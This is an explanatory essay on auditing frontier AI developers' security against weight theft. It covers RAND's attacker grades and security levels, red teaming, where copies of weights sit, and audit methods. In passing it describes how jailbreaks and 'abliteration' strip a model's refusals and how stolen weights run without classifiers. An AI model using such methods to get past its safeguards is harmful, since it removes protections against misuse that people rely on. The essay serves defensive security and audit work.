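# Auditing frontier AI models for weight theft, and using red-team findings to decide on release

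## What weight theft is and what an audit checks

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. They encode the model's abilities, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. Weight theft, also called exfiltration, means copying the weights without the right to do so. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build such models, keep the weights private and sell the public access to the running model. An audit of weight security uses evidence to check whether a company's defences would stop the thieves it has reason to expect. Some of that evidence comes from red teams, people who attack a company or its model with permission. Their findings also bear on whether the company should release the model.

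Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts, listed 38 ways of getting at weights, and graded attackers and defences from one to five. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the Financial Times reported in late 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third grade of defence. A company at that grade can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The story relies on two unnamed sources, so it gives outsiders a reason to want an audit but cannot replace one.

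### The weights and the machines that hold them

A single weight commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes. RAND puts frontier models in the terabyte range, though its figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. The files in daily use may be smaller, because operators often store each number less precisely to save money. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that companies commonly serve models at a half or even a quarter of full size. Half a terabyte to a few terabytes is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but easy to carry out of a building on a portable drive.

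Model weights are worth stealing because a thief can run the model without paying the much larger cost of training it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

A developer that sells access to a model cannot keep its weights locked away, because a machine has to run each user's request through them, and go through them again for every token of the answer. This process is called inference. An inference server holds the weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and answers requests all day.

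*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest design on paper. Its draft requirements are for a developer that wants to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The design cuts the developer's network off from the outside world and puts every system that reads the weights directly, including for inference, in a still more closed zone inside that network. This can work for training, research and use by the company's own staff, but not for a chatbot with customers, because some path has to stay open between the customer and the machine with the weights, however many checks the developer puts along it.

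Serving a model also creates more places from which its weights can be stolen. *CloakLM (2026)*, a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, points to the rented accelerators, shared data centres and scattered sites on which a popular model runs. The weights stay unchanged across millions of requests, so a thief who needs weeks to extract them all will be copying the same file throughout.

### Four losses under one name

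Talk of "stolen AI" covers at least four different events, and a defence against one may be useless against the next.

Stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself, to run, train further or sell. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Computing power is an obstacle for an amateur with a laptop, but hardly one for a state or a rival company.

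In unauthorised use, an intruder runs the model at the owner's expense while the weights stay on the owner's servers. The intruder typically gets in with a stolen API key (the password a customer's software uses to call the model) or through a server left open to the internet. In 2026 the security firm Symantec set up an open server as a decoy. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys and probes for configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026). One intruder sent the decoy full instructions for an automated campaign of break-ins, together with a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a commercial model from refusing. This intruder still had to get past the model's safeguards, which a weight thief can leave behind, and would have lost access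 to the model as soon as its owner closed the server.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities but none of its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale. Brown and colleagues observe that models distilled through queries alone typically fall well short of the one they imitate.

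Writers disagree on whether distillation counts as weight theft. RAND lists it among the ways of attacking the weights, next to model extraction, in which an attacker works out some of the actual weights from a model's answers. Brown and colleagues treat distillation as a different aim from getting the weights out. An auditor who reads "we have found no sign of weight theft" in a company's report should ask which usage the company follows, because the claim covers much more under RAND's.

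A developer can also lose its research secrets, the methods that let it build better or cheaper models than others can. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare this loss with weight theft in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report. Stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability". To benefit from a stolen training method, a thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to train a model, but can then use the method in every later model too. The report cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives some idea of what such secrets are worth.

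Methods are also much harder to contain than weights, because a researcher can give away a decisive idea in a few sentences but can't pass on a terabyte of numbers in conversation. A company may therefore guard its weights well and its methods badly, so an audit that finds the weights secure is not evidence that the methods are. Poor weight security does put methods at risk, though, since a thief who studies stolen weights can learn some of the methods behind them.

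### Why nobody can undo the theft

After a weight theft, the owner still has the file, so it may not notice, and if it does, there is little it can do. A company can replace a leaked password or patch a software flaw, but it can't disable stolen weights. They work for whoever holds them, and the thief can make as many further copies as storage allows. RAND already counted one case in 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A developer can hide a mark in the weights that later shows where a copy came from, and Brown and colleagues recommend this as cheap and effective. The mark helps an investigator but doesn't impair the copy.

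The copy also runs without most of the safeguards that made the original fit to offer to the public. Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers as they pass through the developer's servers. In May 2025, when Anthropic announced stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4, it described classifiers that check inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A thief can run the weights without these classifiers. The developer also can't monitor how the thief uses the model, because no traffic from the thief's machine reaches the developer, and it can't ban the thief's account, because the thief doesn't need one.

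Training puts refusals into the weights, so a thief gets them too, but can remove them. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users remove these models' refusals by a process called abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That count doesn't measure how well each version works, but a weight thief has the same full access to the weights as the people who made those versions, and can also work unobserved.

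### Audits, evaluations and two kinds of red team

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party uses evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate, or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. This is stricter than common usage, in which "audit" can mean almost any outside look at an AI company. The paper uses "evaluation" much more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Counting how many dangerous questions a model answers, for example, is an evaluation but not an audit. Verification, which means confirming one specific claim, is a large part of what auditors do.

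Anthropic says that two people must authorise access to its weights. To verify this, an auditor would sample accesses from the logs and check each for a second approval. The auditor would then have the harder task of finding out whether anyone can reach the weights without leaving a log entry.

A certification is the formal statement, after such an examination, that a company met a named standard. It applies only to the conditions the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certifications to expire or be reviewed again when their underlying assumptions no longer hold. Something as small as a research team copying the weights to a new cluster can break those assumptions, because the earlier list of copies is then incomplete.

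Some of the evidence comes from red teams, of which there are two kinds. A security red team attacks the company's systems, staff and premises as a thief would, to see whether it can get to the weights. A model red team tries to find out what the model can be made to do. Brundage and colleagues list two versions of the model that outside testers may need for this second kind of work. Testers can use the production version, which has all its safeguards in place, to see what a customer could get. They can use a low-mitigation version, which has as few safeguards as possible, to see what the model is able to do when refusals don't hide it. If a developer says only that it "red-teamed" a release, readers can't tell which of these kinds of testing was done.

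Security auditors and red-teamers have different specialties and can easily work without ever meeting. But their results need to be read together, because the damage a stolen copy could do depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The more dangerous it is without them, the more protection its weights need. Under Anthropic's policy, when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance, the company must strengthen both its safeguards against misuse and its security against theft. The stricter standard it applied to Claude Opus 4 is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

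The link between a model's dangerous abilities and the security of its weights is looser in practice than in theory. Anthropic applied the stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether the model needed it, which was sensible because security takes longer to build than a test takes to run. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware, so developers have to guess at the abilities of models they have not trained yet. Testing a model without safeguards gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a stolen copy could become, because a thief can train the copy further. Developers also have reason to guard harmless models, since one that cost $100 million is still worth stealing, though the loss would fall mainly on its owner.

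Safeguard test results, however good, are not relevant to this reasoning about theft. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with considerable knowledge of virology. The model red team sends 400 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen to the version that customers will use, and gets useful help on 2. With the safeguards off, it gets useful help on 310. Meanwhile, a security red team starts from a contractor's laptop and reaches a backup of the weights after nine days.

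A manager who sees only the first figure will want to release the model, without knowing that a thief who followed the contractor's route would have the version that helped with 310 requests. Even perfect filters would not stop that thief from using it, and delaying the release would not help much, since the backup already exists. The developer has to close the route and look for others like it. If the model had helped with only 3 requests when its safeguards were off, the same nine-day route would still be an expensive embarrassment for the company, but the public would have much less to fear from it.

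## Choosing the level of security to audit against

A red team that gets from a contractor's laptop to the weights in nine days has found a failure only if the developer has committed to keeping out attackers who could do the same. No developer can keep out every possible thief, so an auditor who doesn't first choose which attackers to audit against will either fail every company or pass any company with a long enough list of security products. Auditors usually choose with RAND's 2024 framework, which matches five grades of attacker with five levels of defence.

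### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5, and applies the grades to operations rather than to people. OC1 covers hobbyists and untargeted bulk attacks. OC2 covers moderate effort by professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity. OC3 covers well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hackers, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise over everything else.

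The same group can therefore fall into two categories, depending on how much effort it makes. A capable gang counts as OC2 when it attacks opportunistically and as OC3 when it puts its full effort into one target. A state's hackers count as OC4 in routine operations and as OC5 when their government makes a target a top priority. So an auditor who asks whether China could steal a model also has to ask how much effort China would put into stealing it.

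RAND's OC3 category groups insiders with outside gangs because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. A developer can therefore be well defended against gangs but badly defended against its own staff, and RAND's scale has no level for that case.

### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND's researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

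| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a back door in the login software |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction |
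| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from a machine's radio emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an engineer |

The researchers included a method in the list if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

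Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker, where 1 means a chance of success below 20 per cent and 5 means a chance above 80 per cent. In an example from RAND's press release (2024), an amateur trying to find and exploit a flaw in the software that runs a model might score 1, and the most capable state might score 5.

The score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. The operation can succeed only if the flaw exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker thinks the attempt is worth its cost and risk. Success means getting closer to the weights, and stealing them may take several such steps.

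These numbers are expert opinion, gathered through a structured process. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The other 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who knew the systems best but had a stake in how strictly they would be judged. The experts gave estimates, reviewed and challenged the provisional scores, and in some cases debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND set aside claims that known cases contradicted and settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic average.

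A low score can also mislead a developer whose model many people want to steal. Suppose a criminal group has a 15 per cent chance of success with some method. The method scores 1, and RAND generally asks developers to defend against a method only from the security level at which it scores above 1. But if ten such groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a good defence would stop all ten groups, but RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall risk.

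### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three lower grades of attacker, but disagreed about physical break-ins, supply chains, spies and the abilities of states. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks, in which attackers work out secrets from signs such as a machine's timing or emissions, and about whether states have a large stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks such as model extraction were.

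The split is unsurprising because states don't publish their methods. RAND's government interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judges by public cases alone will underestimate such attackers, but this secrecy also means that outsiders have to take the higher scores largely on trust.

The experts were similarly divided over defences. They agreed on what the two lowest levels require and argued over details of the third, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought that third-level measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Most experts would therefore accept an auditor's finding that a company falls short of SL2, but they disagree about what would justify a finding that it has reached SL4.

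### What each level adds

RAND numbers the levels SL1 to SL5, and each includes all the measures of those below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Ordinary good practice, such as prompt updates, access logs and a second login factor |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | The same basics everywhere, without gaps, and outside security reviews |
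| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Far fewer ways to reach the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Critical protections in hardware, security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

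The kind of work changes at higher levels. SL2 mostly requires thoroughness. At SL3 the developer has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. At SL4 the developer stops trusting software for anything critical, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres. RAND is also more cautious in defining SL5. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach for everyone.

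Each security level has a definition and a benchmark, and people who cite a level often don't say which they mean. A system meets the definition of SL3 if it will probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark for SL3 is a list of measures that RAND's experts thought were the minimum needed to achieve this. A company can adopt every measure on the list and still not meet the definition, for instance because a researcher left a copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

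This gap raises an objection to security levels of any kind, which is that companies will treat the levels as a checklist and stop thinking about thieves. RAND concedes that a framework with too many prescriptions can draw attention away from what a particular company needs, and writes that its own benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its press release repeats the point. Boards, journalists and regulators can still use the levels as grades, and the levels are an obvious choice for that purpose.

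Having no common scale is worse, though, because each company then decides for itself what good security is, and RAND observes that organisations can reach very different answers. That is much less tolerable when a theft could harm people who had no say than when a company risks only its own money.

An auditor can avoid most of the box-ticking by using the list mainly to find failures. A company that lacks many of the SL3 measures and has no equivalents probably won't stop an OC3 attacker. If a company has them all, the auditor should make a serious attempt to break in, because only the result of that attempt is good evidence of whether a real attacker would succeed. The auditor also shouldn't average the results across categories. Excellent software security doesn't compensate for a guard who can be bribed, so a company with eight strong categories and one weak one is about as secure as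 the weak one.

### From a model's abilities to a target

RAND's security levels match measures to the attackers they are likely to stop, but RAND doesn't prescribe a level for any particular model. To choose one, the auditor has to establish what the model can do without its safeguards, who would gain most from that, and how much effort they would put into stealing the model.

Terrorist organisations would gain a great deal from a model that can help people with little training make a biological weapon. RAND places the well-funded organisations in OC3, so an auditor should require at least SL3 for such a model. A state with its own weapons laboratories would gain less from that ability, though it might want the model for other reasons.

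A model that can break encryption needs a higher security target. According to Protothema, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A service with years of stored messages could well justify a top-priority operation to steal such a model, so the auditor should start from SL5 and ask for reasons to go lower.

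The target also has to allow for models the company has not trained yet. An auditor who sets the level for today's model will approve a building whose security is inadequate by the time it opens.

Companies make this choice themselves in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy describes attackers in the most detail. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026, has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's third version recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

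Anthropic's own commitment is more modest. Its standard for its most capable models is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is sometimes confused with SL3. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier version of the policy, under which ASL-3 should stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised insiders.

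That exclusion matters because RAND's third level has no such exception, so a developer could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on insiders. Critics have also complained that "sophisticated insiders" may cover hundreds of people, some of whom don't work for Anthropic. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the attackers in scope include staff at the cloud companies that house the weights, and that Anthropic is in breach of its policy because it can't stop them. Whether that is right depends on how Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders, so an auditor should get that distinction in writing before starting work.

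The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework directly recommended a RAND level for each capability threshold: SL2 for substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Anthropic therefore aimed to defend against a stronger attacker than Google DeepMind did for roughly the same help with biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a "High" standard of security for models with high capability. It described that standard through types of control, such as access management and outside audits, and did not tie it to a RAND level, so an OpenAI auditor working from that text would have had to choose which attacker to audit against. Companies revise these documents often, so an audit has to use the wording in force when it begins.

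It is best to audit against both the level of security the company has promised and the level the model's abilities require. Testing against the first shows whether the company keeps its word, and testing against the second shows whether the promise was enough. On present evidence, companies would often meet the first level but not the second.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The best-known public assessment of any developer's security is still an anonymously sourced one, published in the Financial Times in early December 2026, that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not independently verify it.

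One expert, Brianna Rosen, commented on the grade on the record. She once worked for the White House National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect themselves. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports her saying that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what a defence against China would need. Rosen now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. The accounts don't make clear whether she took part in the assessments or reached her view separately.

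The public also doesn't know who did the assessments, when they did them or who paid. Nobody has said whether the assessors compared the companies with RAND's list of measures or tried to break in, or whether the grade covers every place that holds the weights, including rented data centres. "Slightly below SL3" could mean a few missing controls or one serious hole that any competent gang would find, and a company would need to respond very differently to each.

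The companies' replies don't help much. Anthropic said defence against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the grade in the replies as Protothema paraphrases them.

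Anthropic had already conceded the main point four months earlier. Its August 2026 risk report said that its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new zero-days. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic also believes that no frontier developer meets the higher standard. Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous grade, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. It is weaker evidence about other developers, whose defences Anthropic can't inspect.

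The August report names ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. (In May 2025 Anthropic had counted more than 100 in all.) Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, without showing which six they apply to. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell which controls work. An auditor should ask for the caveats first.

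The report also describes an incident relevant to the insider question. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody reached any weights. Low-level outsiders with some existing access gained the use of a restricted model but not its weights, which is roughly what one would hope for from a defence built against OC3. This one incident doesn't show whether such a defence would stop a contractor who was trying to steal the weights.

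Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Its other safeguards also make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive to anyone who wants an unrestricted model, because the company is checking customers more strictly and making distillation less useful.

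### Building for the fifth level

The draft SL5 standard of 2026 is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. It selects controls from the catalogue, tightens some and adds others to suit AI data centres. An auditor who has worked for the government will recognise most of the structure.

The draft starts with what takes longest to change: facilities, hardware and the organisation's own skills. A company can change a password rule in an afternoon, but it can't quickly move a wall or replace thousands of chips bought without the right protections. The aim is to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which, according to the draft, means starting now. A company that met every requirement in the draft would have a site where SL5 was achievable, but it would not yet be at SL5, because the draft leaves most of the quicker measures for later.

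The group behind the draft, the SL5 Task Force, follows the same idea. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with about 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. The group wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. Until then, they can keep working at their present speed. Although SL5 itself is a distant goal, an auditor can check for this readiness today in building plans and purchase contracts.

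The weak point is timing, since the task force itself thinks it likely that, on the present course, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is right, the models that most need SL5 will exist a year or two before the buildings needed to protect them at that level.

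Anthropic has tried a small part of the stricter design. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and the company did not build matching physical security. Its nearer goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and it gives no assurance of any particular level of protection against future attackers.

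### Research speed and government help

Developers have not gone further mainly because stronger security would slow them down. Rosen said it would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access. All of these hinder people who adjust and test models all day, and she told the Financial Times that the result would be slower improvement and a real economic loss. RAND's experts disagreed most about the same measures, those that would damage productivity and collaboration. Anthropic's prototype could help show how large the loss is, but the roadmap gives no figure.

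*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the government should treat the leading developers as strategic national assets. Arnold thinks it naive to rely on companies' own incentives to protect what they have built, as those who favour light regulation would, because secure data centres and trusted supply chains take years to build while models improve in months. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

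Arnold, like most others who argue for military-grade security, also fears that China will build the most powerful systems first, and such security could bring that about if it slows American developers enough. This problem for his argument is smaller than it looks, because a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model. But how much speed to give up depends on how likely a theft is and how large the slowdown would be, and the public has no good figures for either.

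A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, while the public shares the benefit, so companies probably don't have enough incentive to reach SL4 on their own. A rule that binds all of them would remove part of that problem. The case for direct government help is even stronger, because companies can't buy some of what SL4 and SL5 require. Rosen points to classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise, and RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community. An auditor without access to classified threat assessments can check whether a company has the measures for SL4, but can't say with much confidence whether they would stop the states that SL4 is meant to stop.

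## Finding every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach them

The security level an auditor chooses has to hold for every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one. The auditor lists all the copies, works out who and what can read each one, and then looks for evidence that the list is wrong. Auditors are most likely to skimp on the last step. A company draws up its list from documents and from what its engineers remember, so the list omits any copy that is undocumented and forgotten.

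### Listing the copies

RAND names five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. Any of them may also involve backups and cloud partners, so the auditor should ask about those separately.

Training alone can leave dozens of copies. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The last few checkpoints are nearly as capable as the finished model. Researchers then make variants, such as a compressed version to save money and a version without refusals for testers inside or outside the company. In the public service, each group of inference servers loads the weights from a copy in nearby storage. When a server crashes, it may write its memory to disk for engineers to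 study, and that file can contain weights.

The people who run storage, training and serving usually know more than the security team about where the weights are and who can reach them. For each copy, the auditor should ask them where it is, which version it is, who asked for it and when it will be deleted. The auditor should record any copy with no owner and no deletion date as a finding.

The developer's own list of copies must be more or less complete depending on the target security level. At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies inside the company's network if the company regularly searches for copies that break its rules, or has a mechanism that prevents such copies. At SL3, the weights must be kept in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't simply make another copy. Even SL2 rules out keeping weights on laptops, but in 2025 researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes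 still held them, as Thiergart said in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres. She expected developers to phase this out.

Copies outside the company are the hardest to check, because the developer depends on someone else's records. Both leaks that RAND counts involved weights that developers had shared with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

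Neither leak seems to have required a break-in at the developer. Both models are now far behind the frontier, and neither case provides much evidence about companies that keep their weights to themselves. But any developer that installs a model on a customer's premises could have its weights leaked in the same way, because their security depends on the customer's staff and servers. The auditor needs the right to inspect the customer's site and logs, and should check that the contract grants it.

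### Keys, people, programs and vendors

A developer should encrypt stored weights so that a stolen file is useless without the key. The auditor then has to find out who can get the key as well as the file. If the key is in a configuration file on the same server, a thief who reaches that server gets both. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping all keys in a key management system, a service that releases them only to users who have proved their identity. The auditor can ask for the list of accounts allowed to get the key, then try to get it with an account that isn't on the list.

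Permission lists usually understate the number of people who can reach a copy. Suppose 12 people have permission to read it, five administrators can add themselves to that group, and another 30 engineers can change the program that loads the weights. Then 47 people can reach the copy, almost four times the number on the list. RAND similarly treats changes to code that can read the weights, and to settings that protect them, as sensitive in the same way as reading the weights.

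At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. If 23 people can copy the weights, an auditor should ask why each of them needs that ability rather than fail the company for the number alone.

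Programs also have accounts. A backup job or monitoring tool may be able to read everything on a server, and it may keep running for years after the engineer who set it up has left. The audit must also count AI agents with staff-level access as insiders, as Thiergart argues.

Vendors are harder to trace because they have vendors of their own. In 2022 attackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its suppliers. RAND reports that this gave them access to 366 companies. At SL3, RAND wants no outside service to have access to the weights, and any supplier that could reach other sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

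The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a vendor can undermine a developer's control over who uses a model. Anthropic had offered the model to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, to help them find flaws in their software before attackers did. A day after Bloomberg reported that a small unauthorised group was using the model, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had detected no compromise of its own systems. This appears to be the incident involving the contractors' API key that Anthropic describes in its August risk report.

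According to Anthropic, the contractors used the model but did not get its weights, so this was not weight theft. An auditor should therefore keep separate lists of everyone who can read the weights and everyone who can run the model, and check that being able to run the model doesn't give anyone a way to reach the weights. An auditor would also want to know how often Anthropic compares a restricted model's actual users with its permitted ones.

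### Comparing the list with scans and logs

Most of the auditor's list of copies and readers is based on what the company's staff have said, so the auditor tests it by searching all the company's storage for files, or groups of files, as large as a model. A search for exact duplicates would miss a compressed version of the same model, which has different contents and a different size. An encrypted archive is even harder to recognise, though its size may reveal it.

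The scan also has to cover accounts that the security team doesn't know about. The easiest way to find them is to go through the bills, because storing terabytes costs money. Any cloud account that appears on an invoice but not in the scan needs explaining. Large amounts of data can escape notice. RAND's examples of careless storage include a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

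Access logs provide a separate check, because nobody can copy a file without reading it. Every full read of the weights should match a server starting up, a copy on the list, or a copy the company can show it has deleted. If the logs contain 230 full reads and the company can account for 228, the auditor still has two to explain. The auditor should also add up partial reads by account, since a thief could take the file in small pieces over several weeks.

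The auditor can test the company's searches by planting a harmless file on the network with the same size and format as the weights. If the company says it scans every week but hasn't found the file after a month, its earlier clean scans are weak evidence that no stray copies exist.

In a hypothetical audit, a developer has one model with two terabytes of weights and lists four copies of them. The auditor reviews 90 days of logs, scans the storage and finds a fifth copy.

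| Copy | Who can read it | What the logs show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model in central storage | 6 storage administrators and the program that distributes new versions | 9 full reads, each with two approvals | Passes |
| Research copy | 3 administrators; 40 researchers can use the model but not open the file | No full reads; the log recorded and blocked the auditor's own attempt to download it | Passes |
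| Public service | 8 on-call engineers and the serving program | 212 full reads, each matching a server start | Passes |
| Cloud partner's copy | 5 of the developer's engineers and an unknown number of the partner's staff | Nothing unusual in the developer's log; the partner has not supplied its own | Not established |
| Old backup, missing from the developer's list | 61 accounts, including a contractor's and an automated job set up by a former employee | 1 full read by the job at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, with no approval | Fails |

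The auditor found the backup through an invoice for a storage account that nobody had mentioned. The backup would have failed the audit even without the Sunday read, because 61 accounts could open it and nobody was watching them. The read could have been a theft, but the auditor traced it to a test cluster, where the job had been putting a fresh copy of the weights for an experiment that ended months ago. That was a sixth copy, and the auditor had to repeat the checks for it.

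The developer's log records only what its own engineers did. Until the cloud partner supplies its records, the auditor doesn't know whether the partner's administrators have read the copy of the weights it holds, and should say so in the findings.

### Controls on copying and the evidence that they work

Central storage is the simplest control to test. The auditor signs in as an ordinary researcher and tries to copy the weights to a new location. If the copy succeeds, the developer is not enforcing its central storage policy.

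Most researchers need to use the weights but don't need a copy of them. RAND therefore wants SL3 developers to put an interface between staff and the weights, and describes three kinds. The first lets staff call only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. The second lets them run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out. The third gives them free use of the weights on an isolated network, in a room where they can't bring storage devices in or out.

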